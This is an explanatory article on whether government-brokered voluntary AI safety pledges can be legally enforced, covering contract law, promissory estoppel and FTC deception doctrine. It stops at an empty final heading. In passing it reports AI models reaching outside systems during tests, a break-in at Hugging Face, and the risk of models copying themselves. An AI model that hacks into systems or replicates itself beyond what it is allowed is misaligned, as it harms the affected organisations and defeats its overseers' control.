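# Legal status and enforceability of government-brokered AI commitments

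## What are government-brokered AI commitments, and what would it mean to enforce one?

Government-brokered AI commitments are public promises about AI safety that companies make at a government's invitation and that no statute requires. A company might promise to test a new model before releasing it, to guard the model against theft, or to publish the point at which it would judge a model too dangerous to deploy. The United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and the G7 have all sponsored such promises since 2023, and most of the best-known Western developers have accepted at least one. None of the documents sets a penalty for breaking a promise. Whether a company that does so can still get into legal trouble depends mostly on laws that predate the pledges, some by many decades.

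A signatory, in this setting, is any company that has publicly accepted a pledge, even if nobody put pen to paper.

### The main instruments

President Joe Biden's administration brokered the earliest of the major pledges on 21 July 2023, when seven companies accepted eight commitments at the White House. These covered security testing before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with a copy run it), ways for outsiders to report flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social harms, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, preserves the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, when the White House called the pledges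 "an important bridge to government action". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add a sixteenth, Apple, which joined in July 2024. They also note that Biden's successor revoked his later executive order on AI, which had legal force, but did not revoke the pledges.

The G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023, while Japan held the group's presidency. The code lists recommended practices for any organisation that builds advanced AI. The leaders did not publish a list of participating companies with it, so companies adopt the code by announcing that they follow it.

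The Seoul commitments came next, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in the city. The British and South Korean governments secured them from 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Each also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, with advice from their home governments when the companies think it appropriate. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit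 2024* (2024).

The US government returned to this method under President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted: internal controls on what a model can do and how it behaves, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) uses the accord's other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

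The newest instrument is the Paris Call, which France launched on 9 November 2026. Governments signed it alongside companies and made promises of their own, such as offering whistleblowers a confidential way to report serious risks. Developers promised, among other things, to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting a model down. The published versions differ on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society signatories, and says the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the developer Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety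 and security* (2026) also include verification among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian version does not. These differences are probably just mix-ups from a busy summit, but a lawyer who wanted to hold a company to the Paris Call would first have to establish which text the company had accepted.

| Instrument | Date | Who asked | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | United States (Biden administration) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
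| Second and third rounds of the same | September 2023; July 2024 | United States (Biden administration) | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI; then Apple |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | G7 | No roster at publication |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai; others later |
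| 2026 White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | United States (Trump administration) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | France | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; Sakana AI on the Canadian list only |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on every list. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord in September but were on neither Paris list six weeks later.

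### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers call documents like the Seoul commitments soft law, meaning written norms that are meant to guide conduct but are not themselves legally binding. A developer can choose not to join the commitments. Hard law consists of binding rules that a court or agency can enforce. The European Union's AI Act is hard law, so a company within its scope must comply whether or not it agreed to, and regulators can fine it if it does not.

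Governments have long used soft law, especially for new technology, as the law firm Freshfields observed after the Seoul summit. One attraction is speed. The Biden administration announced its pledges while it was still drafting the executive order and before Congress had passed anything. Wang and colleagues also mention flexibility, since companies can try different ways of meeting the same aim and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems.

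Wang and colleagues' list of drawbacks is longer. Without a penalty, a company may decline to join, or it may join and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in a way that outsiders cannot check. Even a well-meaning company may struggle to keep a promise that depends on suppliers or rivals who have not made it. They also note that nobody set up a way to monitor what companies did under the 2023 commitments. Later pledges have drawn similar complaints. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power.

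These documents are soft law, but that label tells us little about what else might happen to a company that ignores one. For example, no law requires a restaurant to serve organic food. But if it advertises organic food and its vegetables aren't organic, it may well have broken the law against misleading customers, even though it made the claim voluntarily.

### Four meanings of "enforceable"

News reports in July 2023 called the White House commitments unenforceable. Within days, several lawyers said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could enforce them. The apparent contradiction arises mostly because "enforce" has several meanings, which are easiest to distinguish by applying each to the same promise.

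In the 2023 fact sheet the companies committed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", with independent experts doing part of the work. Suppose that a signatory now releases its most powerful model yet and that no outside expert has ever examined it. (That is the easy case. A harder one is a company that runs the tests, gets alarming results and releases the model anyway. The research organisation behind GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noticed that the commitments do not explicitly state how test results should bear on the decision to release, so this company could argue that it had kept its word.)

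**The document itself binds.** In this sense, if somebody with standing to sue, perhaps the government that asked for the pledge, showed in court that the outside testing never took place, the court could order the company to test or to pay, even if the company had not misled or hurt anyone. The pledge would have to be a contract, or a statute would have to give it force, and its exact wording would then matter a great deal. The reporters who wrote "unenforceable" in 2023 had this meaning in mind. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before the public gets them, but it also calls the commitments voluntary, and it is hard to read "duty" there as a legal term. Trump was more candid about his own accord, which he described as "morally binding". Duball reports that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce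 it, and according to Mascellino it creates no new regulatory requirements.

**Another law punishes false promises.** Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and it is the law that the lawyers who spoke up in 2023 had in mind. The company's offence would be leading customers to believe in outside testing that did not happen. This differs from breaching a binding document, because a rival that skipped the same tests without ever promising them would have deceived nobody. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do, and it is far from obvious that people choose a chatbot because of a White House fact sheet. Duball noticed that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing after the 2026 accord, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The omission means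 little, because he was talking about people who misuse AI, and a president's remarks to reporters do not change what the FTC Act covers.

**A court treats the pledge as evidence in a different claim.** Suppose the untested model helps an intruder steal a hospital's records, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The court has to decide what a careful developer would have done. The hospital's lawyers could produce the pledge to show that the developer and most of its competitors treated outside testing before release as part of responsible practice. That might be persuasive, and the pledge might even carry some weight against a developer that never signed, as a sign of what the industry regards as normal. The hospital would still have to prove the rest of its case, including that proper testing would have caught the problem. If the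 model harms nobody, there is no claim for the pledge to support. Lawsuits over the conduct of AI models now exist. Duball mentions a class action, based on a California computer-fraud statute, against OpenAI over a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

**A later statute adopts the content.** A legislature could make outside testing compulsory. A developer that skipped it would break the statute whether or not it had signed a pledge, and the pledge would matter only as the source of the idea. Calling this enforcement of the pledge is a stretch, because a new duty to test would not normally apply to a model released the year before. But the people behind these documents have tended to expect this outcome. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intend their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The signatories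 of the 2026 accord likewise accepted that turning their measures into law may eventually make sense. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments and said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

So the reporters and the lawyers of 2023 could both be right, because a company that skipped the tests it had promised would not have breached a binding agreement but might have deceived its customers.

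At the first AI safety summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). None of the four routes seems likely to have helped the institute at that point. The companies had made their promise to a government, so it would be hard to argue that they had deceived consumers. There was no public sign of a contract or of an injured plaintiff, and Parliament had not made such testing compulsory. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the new agreements in Seoul "speak for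 themselves".

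## What do the documents oblige companies to do, and are they contracts?

A pledge can bind a company directly only if it contains a promise that a court could recognise and measure. The pledges vary widely in this, sometimes within a single paragraph. A company may commit to something an outsider could check, such as a report on every major release, and in the next line only recognise that some other goal matters. None of the five texts sets a penalty, and only the Seoul commitments came with a deadline.

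| Instrument | Typical verbs | Models covered | Duration | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | "commit to", "work toward", "invest in", "prioritize" | Mostly generative models above a stated level | Until regulations on substantially the same issues | Nobody named |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | "should", "are encouraged to" | The most advanced AI systems | Open-ended, with revisions | Monitoring tools to follow later |
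| Seoul commitments | "undertake", "will", "commit not to" | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | Open-ended, though approaches "may evolve" | Mainly the company itself |
| 2026 White House Accord | "implement", "empower", "partner with" | Frontier models | No end date | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee |
| Paris Call | "commit to", "acknowledge", "recognize" | Frontier models | Open-ended | National authorities and outside evaluators, with qualifications |

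### The 2023 White House commitments

The White House published the full text of the July 2023 commitments as well as the better-known fact sheet. The verbs in the full text's eight headings vary considerably in strength. Companies "commit to" red-teaming (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses) but only "work toward" sharing information about risks. They "invest in" security and "prioritize" research on social harms, and it is hard to imagine a judge deciding how much investment was enough.

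The paragraphs under the headings are often firmer. Companies commit to giving access to unreleased model weights only to people whose jobs require it. They also commit to publishing a report for each significant new release, covering the safety evaluations, the main limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Anyone can check whether such a report exists, and if a court found a duty to publish one, it would know what to order.

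The promise of outside testing is looser in the full text than in the fact sheet. In the fact sheet, the companies commit to testing their systems "before their release", whereas in the full text they commit to developing a red-teaming "regime" that draws on independent experts "for all major public releases", without explicitly saying when. The fact sheet is probably still a fair summary, because the White House describes testing before release in its preface, and the companies' reports must cover tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", which would make little sense after release. But a company that released a model no outside expert had examined could argue that it was still developing its regime.

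A scope clause also limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, took this to mean that the promises covered only the next generation of models. On that reading, they did not cover the systems people were using in July 2023.

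The word "current" becomes more ambiguous as time passes. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every flagship model released in the past two years. If it refers to the date of each new release, a company could skip the tests whenever its new model was slightly weaker than a rival's best. The list of named models favours the fixed date, so a court would probably compare a new model with GPT-4 rather than with the best model available at the time.

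The eight companies that joined in September 2023 accepted a different text. In the White House version for that round, the clause covers only models that beat the signatory's own "current most advanced model", whatever its rivals have built. This makes sense for a firm like Salesforce, which might never have built a model above the industry frontier and so might have had nothing to test under the earlier wording. But the new clause names no models, so it is less clear which date "current" refers to. A company that launches a flagship and then a cheaper, weaker version might not have to report on the second, even if far more people use it.

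The September text also contains extra qualifications. Companies commit to share information and test their models "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and to pay attention to particular dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A developer that had signed a confidentiality agreement with a customer could cite the reference to contracts as a reason for not disclosing a problem. Anyone who accuses a signatory of breaking "the White House commitments" therefore has to find out which version it accepted.

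Both versions contain the same sentence on duration, which says the companies "intend" their promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" are in place. On its face, this describes what the companies had in mind, so a company that later changed its mind could say the statement was true at the time. The sentence also doesn't specify whose regulations count. The European Union and California have since legislated on some of the same subjects, but Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. Because the regulations need only cover substantially the same issues, a weak law on testing could arguably end a stronger promise to test.

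Within days of the announcement, David Morar and Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America pointed out in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023) that American legislation "may be a long time coming", so the pledges might have to work without it for years. They called the text vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. For example, companies promised to develop watermarks but gave no date for releasing them. They wanted interim reports, independent audits and agreed consequences, set with help from civil society groups, for companies that fell short. The September text had none of these.

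### Hiroshima, Seoul and Paris

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the weakest wording of the five. The G7 describe it as "voluntary guidance" and a "living document". It contains eleven actions, and almost every sentence about what companies do uses "should" or "are encouraged to". The word "commit" appears a few times. In one passage, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", and the list that follows closely resembles the White House list of July 2023, including the risk of models copying themselves. The drafters seem to have borrowed the American passage and kept the verb "commit".

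A company that announces it follows the code has therefore accepted recommendations, which are difficult to breach. The G7 governments themselves made one of the clearer promises, to develop proposals for monitoring tools. The OECD, a policy research organization of mostly rich countries, opened a voluntary reporting scheme for the code in February 2025.

The Seoul commitments are stricter. Companies "undertake" to develop their models responsibly, a verb lawyers often use for binding promises, and most of the later sentences follow the words "They will". Unusually, the commitments also set a deadline. Each company had to publish its safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sixteen companies agreed to publish at Seoul and four more joined later,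 while twelve companies had published a policy. At least eight of the twenty had therefore not published one by the time of that count. The commitments attached no consequence to missing the deadline.

The companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that repeats the eight White House commitments almost item by item. So signatories like Naver of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China, which had never dealt with the Biden administration, accepted much the same list ten months later. The Seoul text replaces the White House scope clause with one covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", a standard that rises as those models improve. A model can therefore be covered at release and fall outside the scope a year later while customers still use it.

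The promise not to develop or deploy a model that crosses a risk threshold is the most demanding commitment in any of these documents, but the surrounding text gives a company several ways to avoid breaching it. The company goes ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", so its own assessment decides the matter. Its approach "may evolve", provided that it explains the change in public, so a company near a threshold could raise the threshold, publish its reasons and carry on. It can also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. But the signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a company whose thresholds were too vague to apply would have failed to meet its commitment.

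Companies commit only to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by disclosing that.

The Paris Call appears to contain the most strongly worded commitment in these documents. In the Dutch government version, the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight. The signatories making this commitment include presidents and prime ministers as well as companies. The sentence sets no standards itself, so it requires nothing where a national authority has not set or recognised any.

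The passage that covers only developers is more cautious. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already refuses outside evaluators could cite that practice in its defence. The shutdown promise is much better, because it applies to training and internal use as well as to public products, and somebody could check whether the mechanism exists. The signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism on warning systems "would help, and what its scope could be". Stanciuc also noted that the Paris Call sets no shared risk limits, so it does not replace the thresholds that Seoul left each company to set for itself.

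### The 2026 White House Accord

President Trump published the September 2026 accord on Truth Social as a page of text and a page of signatures, and the executives signed it personally. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) contains the longest extracts. The signatories first state their belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", then set out four layers of control.

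The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers want) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies are also to ensure that none of their models hacks or enters technical systems "in unintended ways". This is a promise about results, which is rare in these texts. If a signatory's model broke into a hospital's network, the company would not have complied with that wording, even if it had good intentions and extensive procedures.

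In the second layer, an internal team makes sure that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same thing. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team, and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

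Large companies have their accounts checked in a similar way, but financial auditors apply accounting standards that their client did not write. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully approve a weak control that worked as designed. This gap may narrow because, according to Mascellino, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The reports go to the board committee, and nothing in the four layers sends them to the government or the public.

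The accord names no regulator, penalty or end date. The signatories also left the timetable open, though the White House has since set some dates. Duball reports that Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and said it was very hard for somebody from outside to get into such complex models. That last remark is hard to reconcile with the third layer, which depends on outsiders getting into the models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared the document to a constitution, though most constitutions have courts to apply them.

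The participants disagreed about what they had committed to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the commitments were only "a start", a phrase Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also used. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as largely done and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Outside commentators were similarly divided. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation,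 but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Both describe a system in which companies largely supervise themselves, and they differ mostly on whether that is a good thing. Wheeler seems to be right about the wording. The four layers do not define "robust" controls, so a company that adopted modest ones could say that it had kept its word.

### Would a court treat a pledge as a contract?

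A contract is a promise, or a set of promises, that the law will enforce. American courts look for an agreement on reasonably definite terms and for consideration, meaning each side gives something in exchange for what it gets. English courts also ask whether the parties intended to create legal relations. American courts put less weight on intent as a separate test, but they normally respect a clear sign that the parties did not want legal consequences.

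A commitment described as "voluntary" can still be a contract, just as a tenant who signs a lease voluntarily still owes the rent. A promise made to the world at large can also be binding. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), an English manufacturer had advertised £100 to anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. Mrs Carlill did, and won her £100. The company argued that nobody should have taken the advertisement seriously, but the court disagreed, citing the advertisement's statement that the company had put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity.

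The AI pledges contain nothing like the £1,000. The clearest evidence of intention in 2023 comes from the White House, which called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", so presumably the commitments themselves were not binding. The 2026 accord looks more like a contract than its predecessors because it is signed, but the president's description suggests that it is not one. English judges considered a similar description in *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, a dispute over a distribution deal for paper goods. The parties had written that their arrangement was not a legal agreement and that they "honourably" pledged themselves to it, and in 1924 the House of Lords accepted that it did not legally bind them. Trump made his remark to reporters, so it is weaker evidence than a clause in the document would be, but a company arguing that nobody expected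 a lawsuit would surely quote it.

Only some of the pledges are definite enough for a court to enforce. A court could enforce the duty to publish a safety framework by a certain summit or to set up a board committee, but a promise to "help address society's greatest challenges" is too vague. The promise of outside testing falls in between. A release with no outside testing is easy to identify, but if a company hired two experts for a weekend, the judge would have to decide how much testing the parties had meant, with little guidance from the text.

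Consideration is probably the biggest obstacle to treating the commitments as contracts in American law. The companies got a White House event and good publicity, but a benefit that merely follows from a promise is not consideration. The promisor has to seek something in exchange for the promise, and the other side has to give it in exchange for that promise. The most obvious consideration would be a government promise to hold back from regulating the companies, but the government made no such promise in 2023. It said in the same document as the commitments that it would "continue to take executive action and pursue bipartisan legislation".

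Another argument is that the companies made their promises to each other. Each might be willing to slow down for testing only if its competitors do the same, and an exchange of promises counts as consideration. On this view, Google could sue OpenAI for skipping an audit. The accord fits this argument better than the 2023 commitments do, because six executives signed one page and agreed to keep meeting. But a company that sued would still have to show that the companies meant to give each other a right to sue, which seems unlikely. They would also worry that an enforceable agreement with competitors about when to withhold products could violate antitrust law.

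#### Relying on a promise

In American law, promissory estoppel is a partial substitute for consideration. A court may enforce a company's promise if the company should have expected somebody to rely on it, somebody did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy, for example to the money the other side wasted by relying on the promise.

The nearest precedent may be a dispute between General Motors and the township of Ypsilanti, Michigan. In the 1980s the township gave the company tax reductions for its Willow Run plant, after a manager told a public hearing that the investment would allow the plant to maintain production and employment if demand was favourable. When General Motors later decided to move the work to Texas, the township sued, and in 1993 a trial judge ordered the company to keep production at Willow Run. The Michigan Court of Appeals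 reversed the order within months. It treated the company's statements as the usual talk of a business seeking a concession and held that they were not a promise the township could reasonably rely on.

Ypsilanti had given up tax revenue, which in some respects gave it a better case than a government would have over an AI pledge. In other respects its case was worse, because the AI companies wrote "commit" and the manager at Willow Run did not. The bigger difficulty is finding somebody who relied on an AI pledge. A customer would need to show that she knew about the pledge and acted differently because of it. A legislature that held off passing a law would be an awkward claimant, partly because legislators have many reasons for not passing laws.

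The UK's AI Safety Institute seems to have a stronger case, but it probably still could not sue. Developers had told the government at Bletchley Park that they would open their models to testing, and the institute could have hired staff and built tests in reliance on that. But English courts generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defence. It can stop a party from going back on a promise to give up an existing right, but it cannot create a new right to sue. An American agency in the same position would have a somewhat better chance.

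#### Suing as an outsider

Even if a court found a contract between the companies and the White House, a member of the public could enforce it only if she were an intended beneficiary, meaning that the parties intended to give people like her a right to performance. Showing that she would have been better off if the company had kept its promise would not be enough.

The federal appeals court for the western United States applied this rule in 2009 in *Doe v. Wal-Mart*. Wal-Mart's contracts with its foreign suppliers included a code of conduct on matters such as pay, hours and child labour. The code also said that Wal-Mart or somebody it chose "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspecting factories, to monitor the standards. Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart, alleging that their employers routinely broke the code, that Wal-Mart knew,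 and that its inspections were inadequate.

The workers lost before trial because the judges decided that Wal-Mart had never promised to inspect. The inspection clause let Wal-Mart cancel orders from a supplier that broke the standards or refused entry, but it did not make Wal-Mart liable to the supplier for failing to inspect. The judges therefore read the clause as reserving a right for Wal-Mart. Because Wal-Mart had not promised the suppliers it would inspect, the workers could not claim to be beneficiaries of such a promise. Their other theories, including negligence, also failed.

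This is discouraging for anyone hoping to base a lawsuit on the word "will". The workers had a commercial contract, which a ChatGPT user relying on a White House pledge would not have, and they were the people the code was supposed to protect. An AI claimant has one advantage, because the signatories of the Seoul commitments and the accord are plainly describing their own conduct, not reserving a right to check on someone else's. But a judge would probably still ask what was supposed to happen if the company did nothing, and the pledges specify no consequence.

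Nearly every government contract benefits the public in some way, so American courts are reluctant to let any member of the public sue over one. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a county enforce agreements in which drug makers had promised the federal government to limit what they charged certain clinics, even though the county ran such clinics. Those agreements differ from AI pledges because they merely repeated terms that Congress had set by statute, but the case suggests that a pledge would need clear words giving outsiders a right to sue.

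### Undertakings and testing agreements

Governments can get firmer promises when they have something to offer in return. OpenAI began as a charity and in 2025 wanted to reorganise the business that the charity controlled. State attorneys general supervise charities, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, could have gone to court to stop the change. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed a memorandum of understanding with the company. OpenAI gave both a series of undertakings.

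Several of these concern safety. When the directors of the new business decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's stated mission, not what shareholders would earn. A safety committee of the nonprofit can still require safeguards, including halting the release of a model. The company must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

Unlike the Seoul promise not to deploy a model above a threshold, OpenAI's undertakings were given to two named officials in exchange for something the company badly wanted, and it is clear who can halt a release. The title "memorandum of understanding" proves little, because people also give it to documents with no legal force. But the attorneys general do not depend on contract law alone. They had power over charitable assets before they negotiated with OpenAI, and they could go to court under that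 power if the company abandoned what it had told them. A member of the public who disliked a release would have no such option, and the undertakings do not oblige the committee to halt anything.

Model-testing agreements are more mixed. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the federal standards agency NIST, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The memoranda are more specific than the 2023 commitments because they identify who does the testing. The institute did not explain in its announcement what would happen if a company withheld a model, or whether the institute could delay a release. NIST also asked members of its AI safety consortium to sign cooperative research and development agreements, a type of contract that federal law provides for.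 These agreements can be binding, but they govern joint research and do not turn a company's public safety pledges into contractual duties.

The British government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is more explicit, stating that it is voluntary and not legally binding. It covers investment and public services, as well as sharing technical information with the UK's institute. Two parties can negotiate and sign a document like this and still agree that neither can sue to enforce it.

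The terms of the newest American arrangement have been harder to examine. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and dated 9 September, urged Trump to publish the framework. The signatories objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Outsiders would need to see the terms to know whether companies merely offer this access or have contracted to provide it.

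## Is a broken AI pledge a deceptive practice under US law?

A company can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act by breaking a promise that no court would treat as a contract. The FTC has to show that the company's words or conduct were likely to mislead consumers about something they care about. It does not have to show that anyone gave something in return for the promise, or that the company meant to create legal rights. A few of the 2023 White House commitments are probably specific enough to support such a case. But nearly all the precedents are settlements, and the best-documented dispute over a pledge, about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025, would have made a fairly weak case.

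### The argument lawyers made in July 2023

The most confident argument for treating a broken AI pledge as deceptive came from Kelley Drye, a law firm known for its advertising practice. In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”*, the firm said the FTC can act against any company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether the promise appears in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. The firm thought the AI pledges were promises of this kind. Senior officials from seven companies had affirmed eight principles at the White House, and some companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, had then announced their commitments on their own websites.

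The firm named two promises it thought the FTC could already enforce: testing models internally and externally, and reporting publicly on their capabilities and limitations. It admitted that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave the companies latitude, that the companies had accepted only what they wanted to accept, and that some commitments described things they already did. The last point may help the FTC, because a claim about what a company already does is easier to prove false than one about what it hopes to do. The firm predicted that the FTC "can find ways to enforce them, and probably will", and added that the states have almost identical powers.

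The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reached a similar but more cautious conclusion, that a company that ignored its public commitments could face a case under Section 5. It also noted that the FTC had warned it would monitor what generative AI companies told the public.

In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), Brandie Nonnecke, who then directed a technology policy lab at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that companies that test their models and report on them will produce many documents the FTC could use as evidence. These would be most useful against a company that tested a model, got bad results and told the public it was safe. A company that never ran the tests would have fewer records, though an investigator could draw conclusions from their absence.

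Nonnecke also thought voluntary pledges had one legal advantage over a statute. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court struck down a Maryland law that required online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, because the law compelled them to speak. A law that forced AI companies to open up their data and models could face the same challenge. A deception case over a broken pledge mostly avoids this problem, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

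### How the FTC decides what is deceptive

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a letter to Congress, the Policy Statement on Deception. Two commissioners dissented, but the agency has kept the test, and the FTC (2016) restated it in nearly the same terms. A company's conduct is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
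2. It would be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, so it is likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct towards it.

"Likely to mislead" means that the FTC does not have to prove that the company actually fooled anyone. An omission can be enough if it makes a true statement misleading. For example, a developer might truthfully announce that outside experts had tested its new model but leave out that they had advised against releasing it.

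A claim is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, but not if only a few people misunderstand it in an absurd way. In the letter, the FTC quotes an old decision that allows sellers to call a pastry Danish even though a few people believe it comes from Denmark. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

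The FTC also judges an advertisement by its "net impression", or overall message, rather than by each sentence separately. An advertisement with a false headline may be deceptive even if its small print is accurate, because many people read only the headline. This could matter a great deal for the 2023 commitments, because the fact sheet is firmer than the full text about outside testing before release. A judge in a contract case would begin with the full text, but the FTC could begin with what an ordinary reader understood, probably that experts test these models before the public gets them. However, the White House wrote the fact sheet, so the FTC would have to show that the company had made the same claim itself, perhaps by repeating it on a product page.

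The FTC presumes materiality in several situations, which often makes it easier to establish. It presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that businesses don't usually promote things their customers don't care about. It also presumes that a claim is material if it significantly involves health or safety. The company can try to rebut these presumptions with evidence.

None of the three conditions concerns the company's state of mind. If a marketing team wrote that independent experts had tested a model because an engineer confused it with an earlier one, the claim would mislead customers even though nobody lied. The FTC could therefore bring a case without evidence that the company planned to deceive the public. Evidence of intent would still help, because the FTC presumes that consumers reasonably understood a claim in the way the company intended.

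### The precedents on voluntary codes

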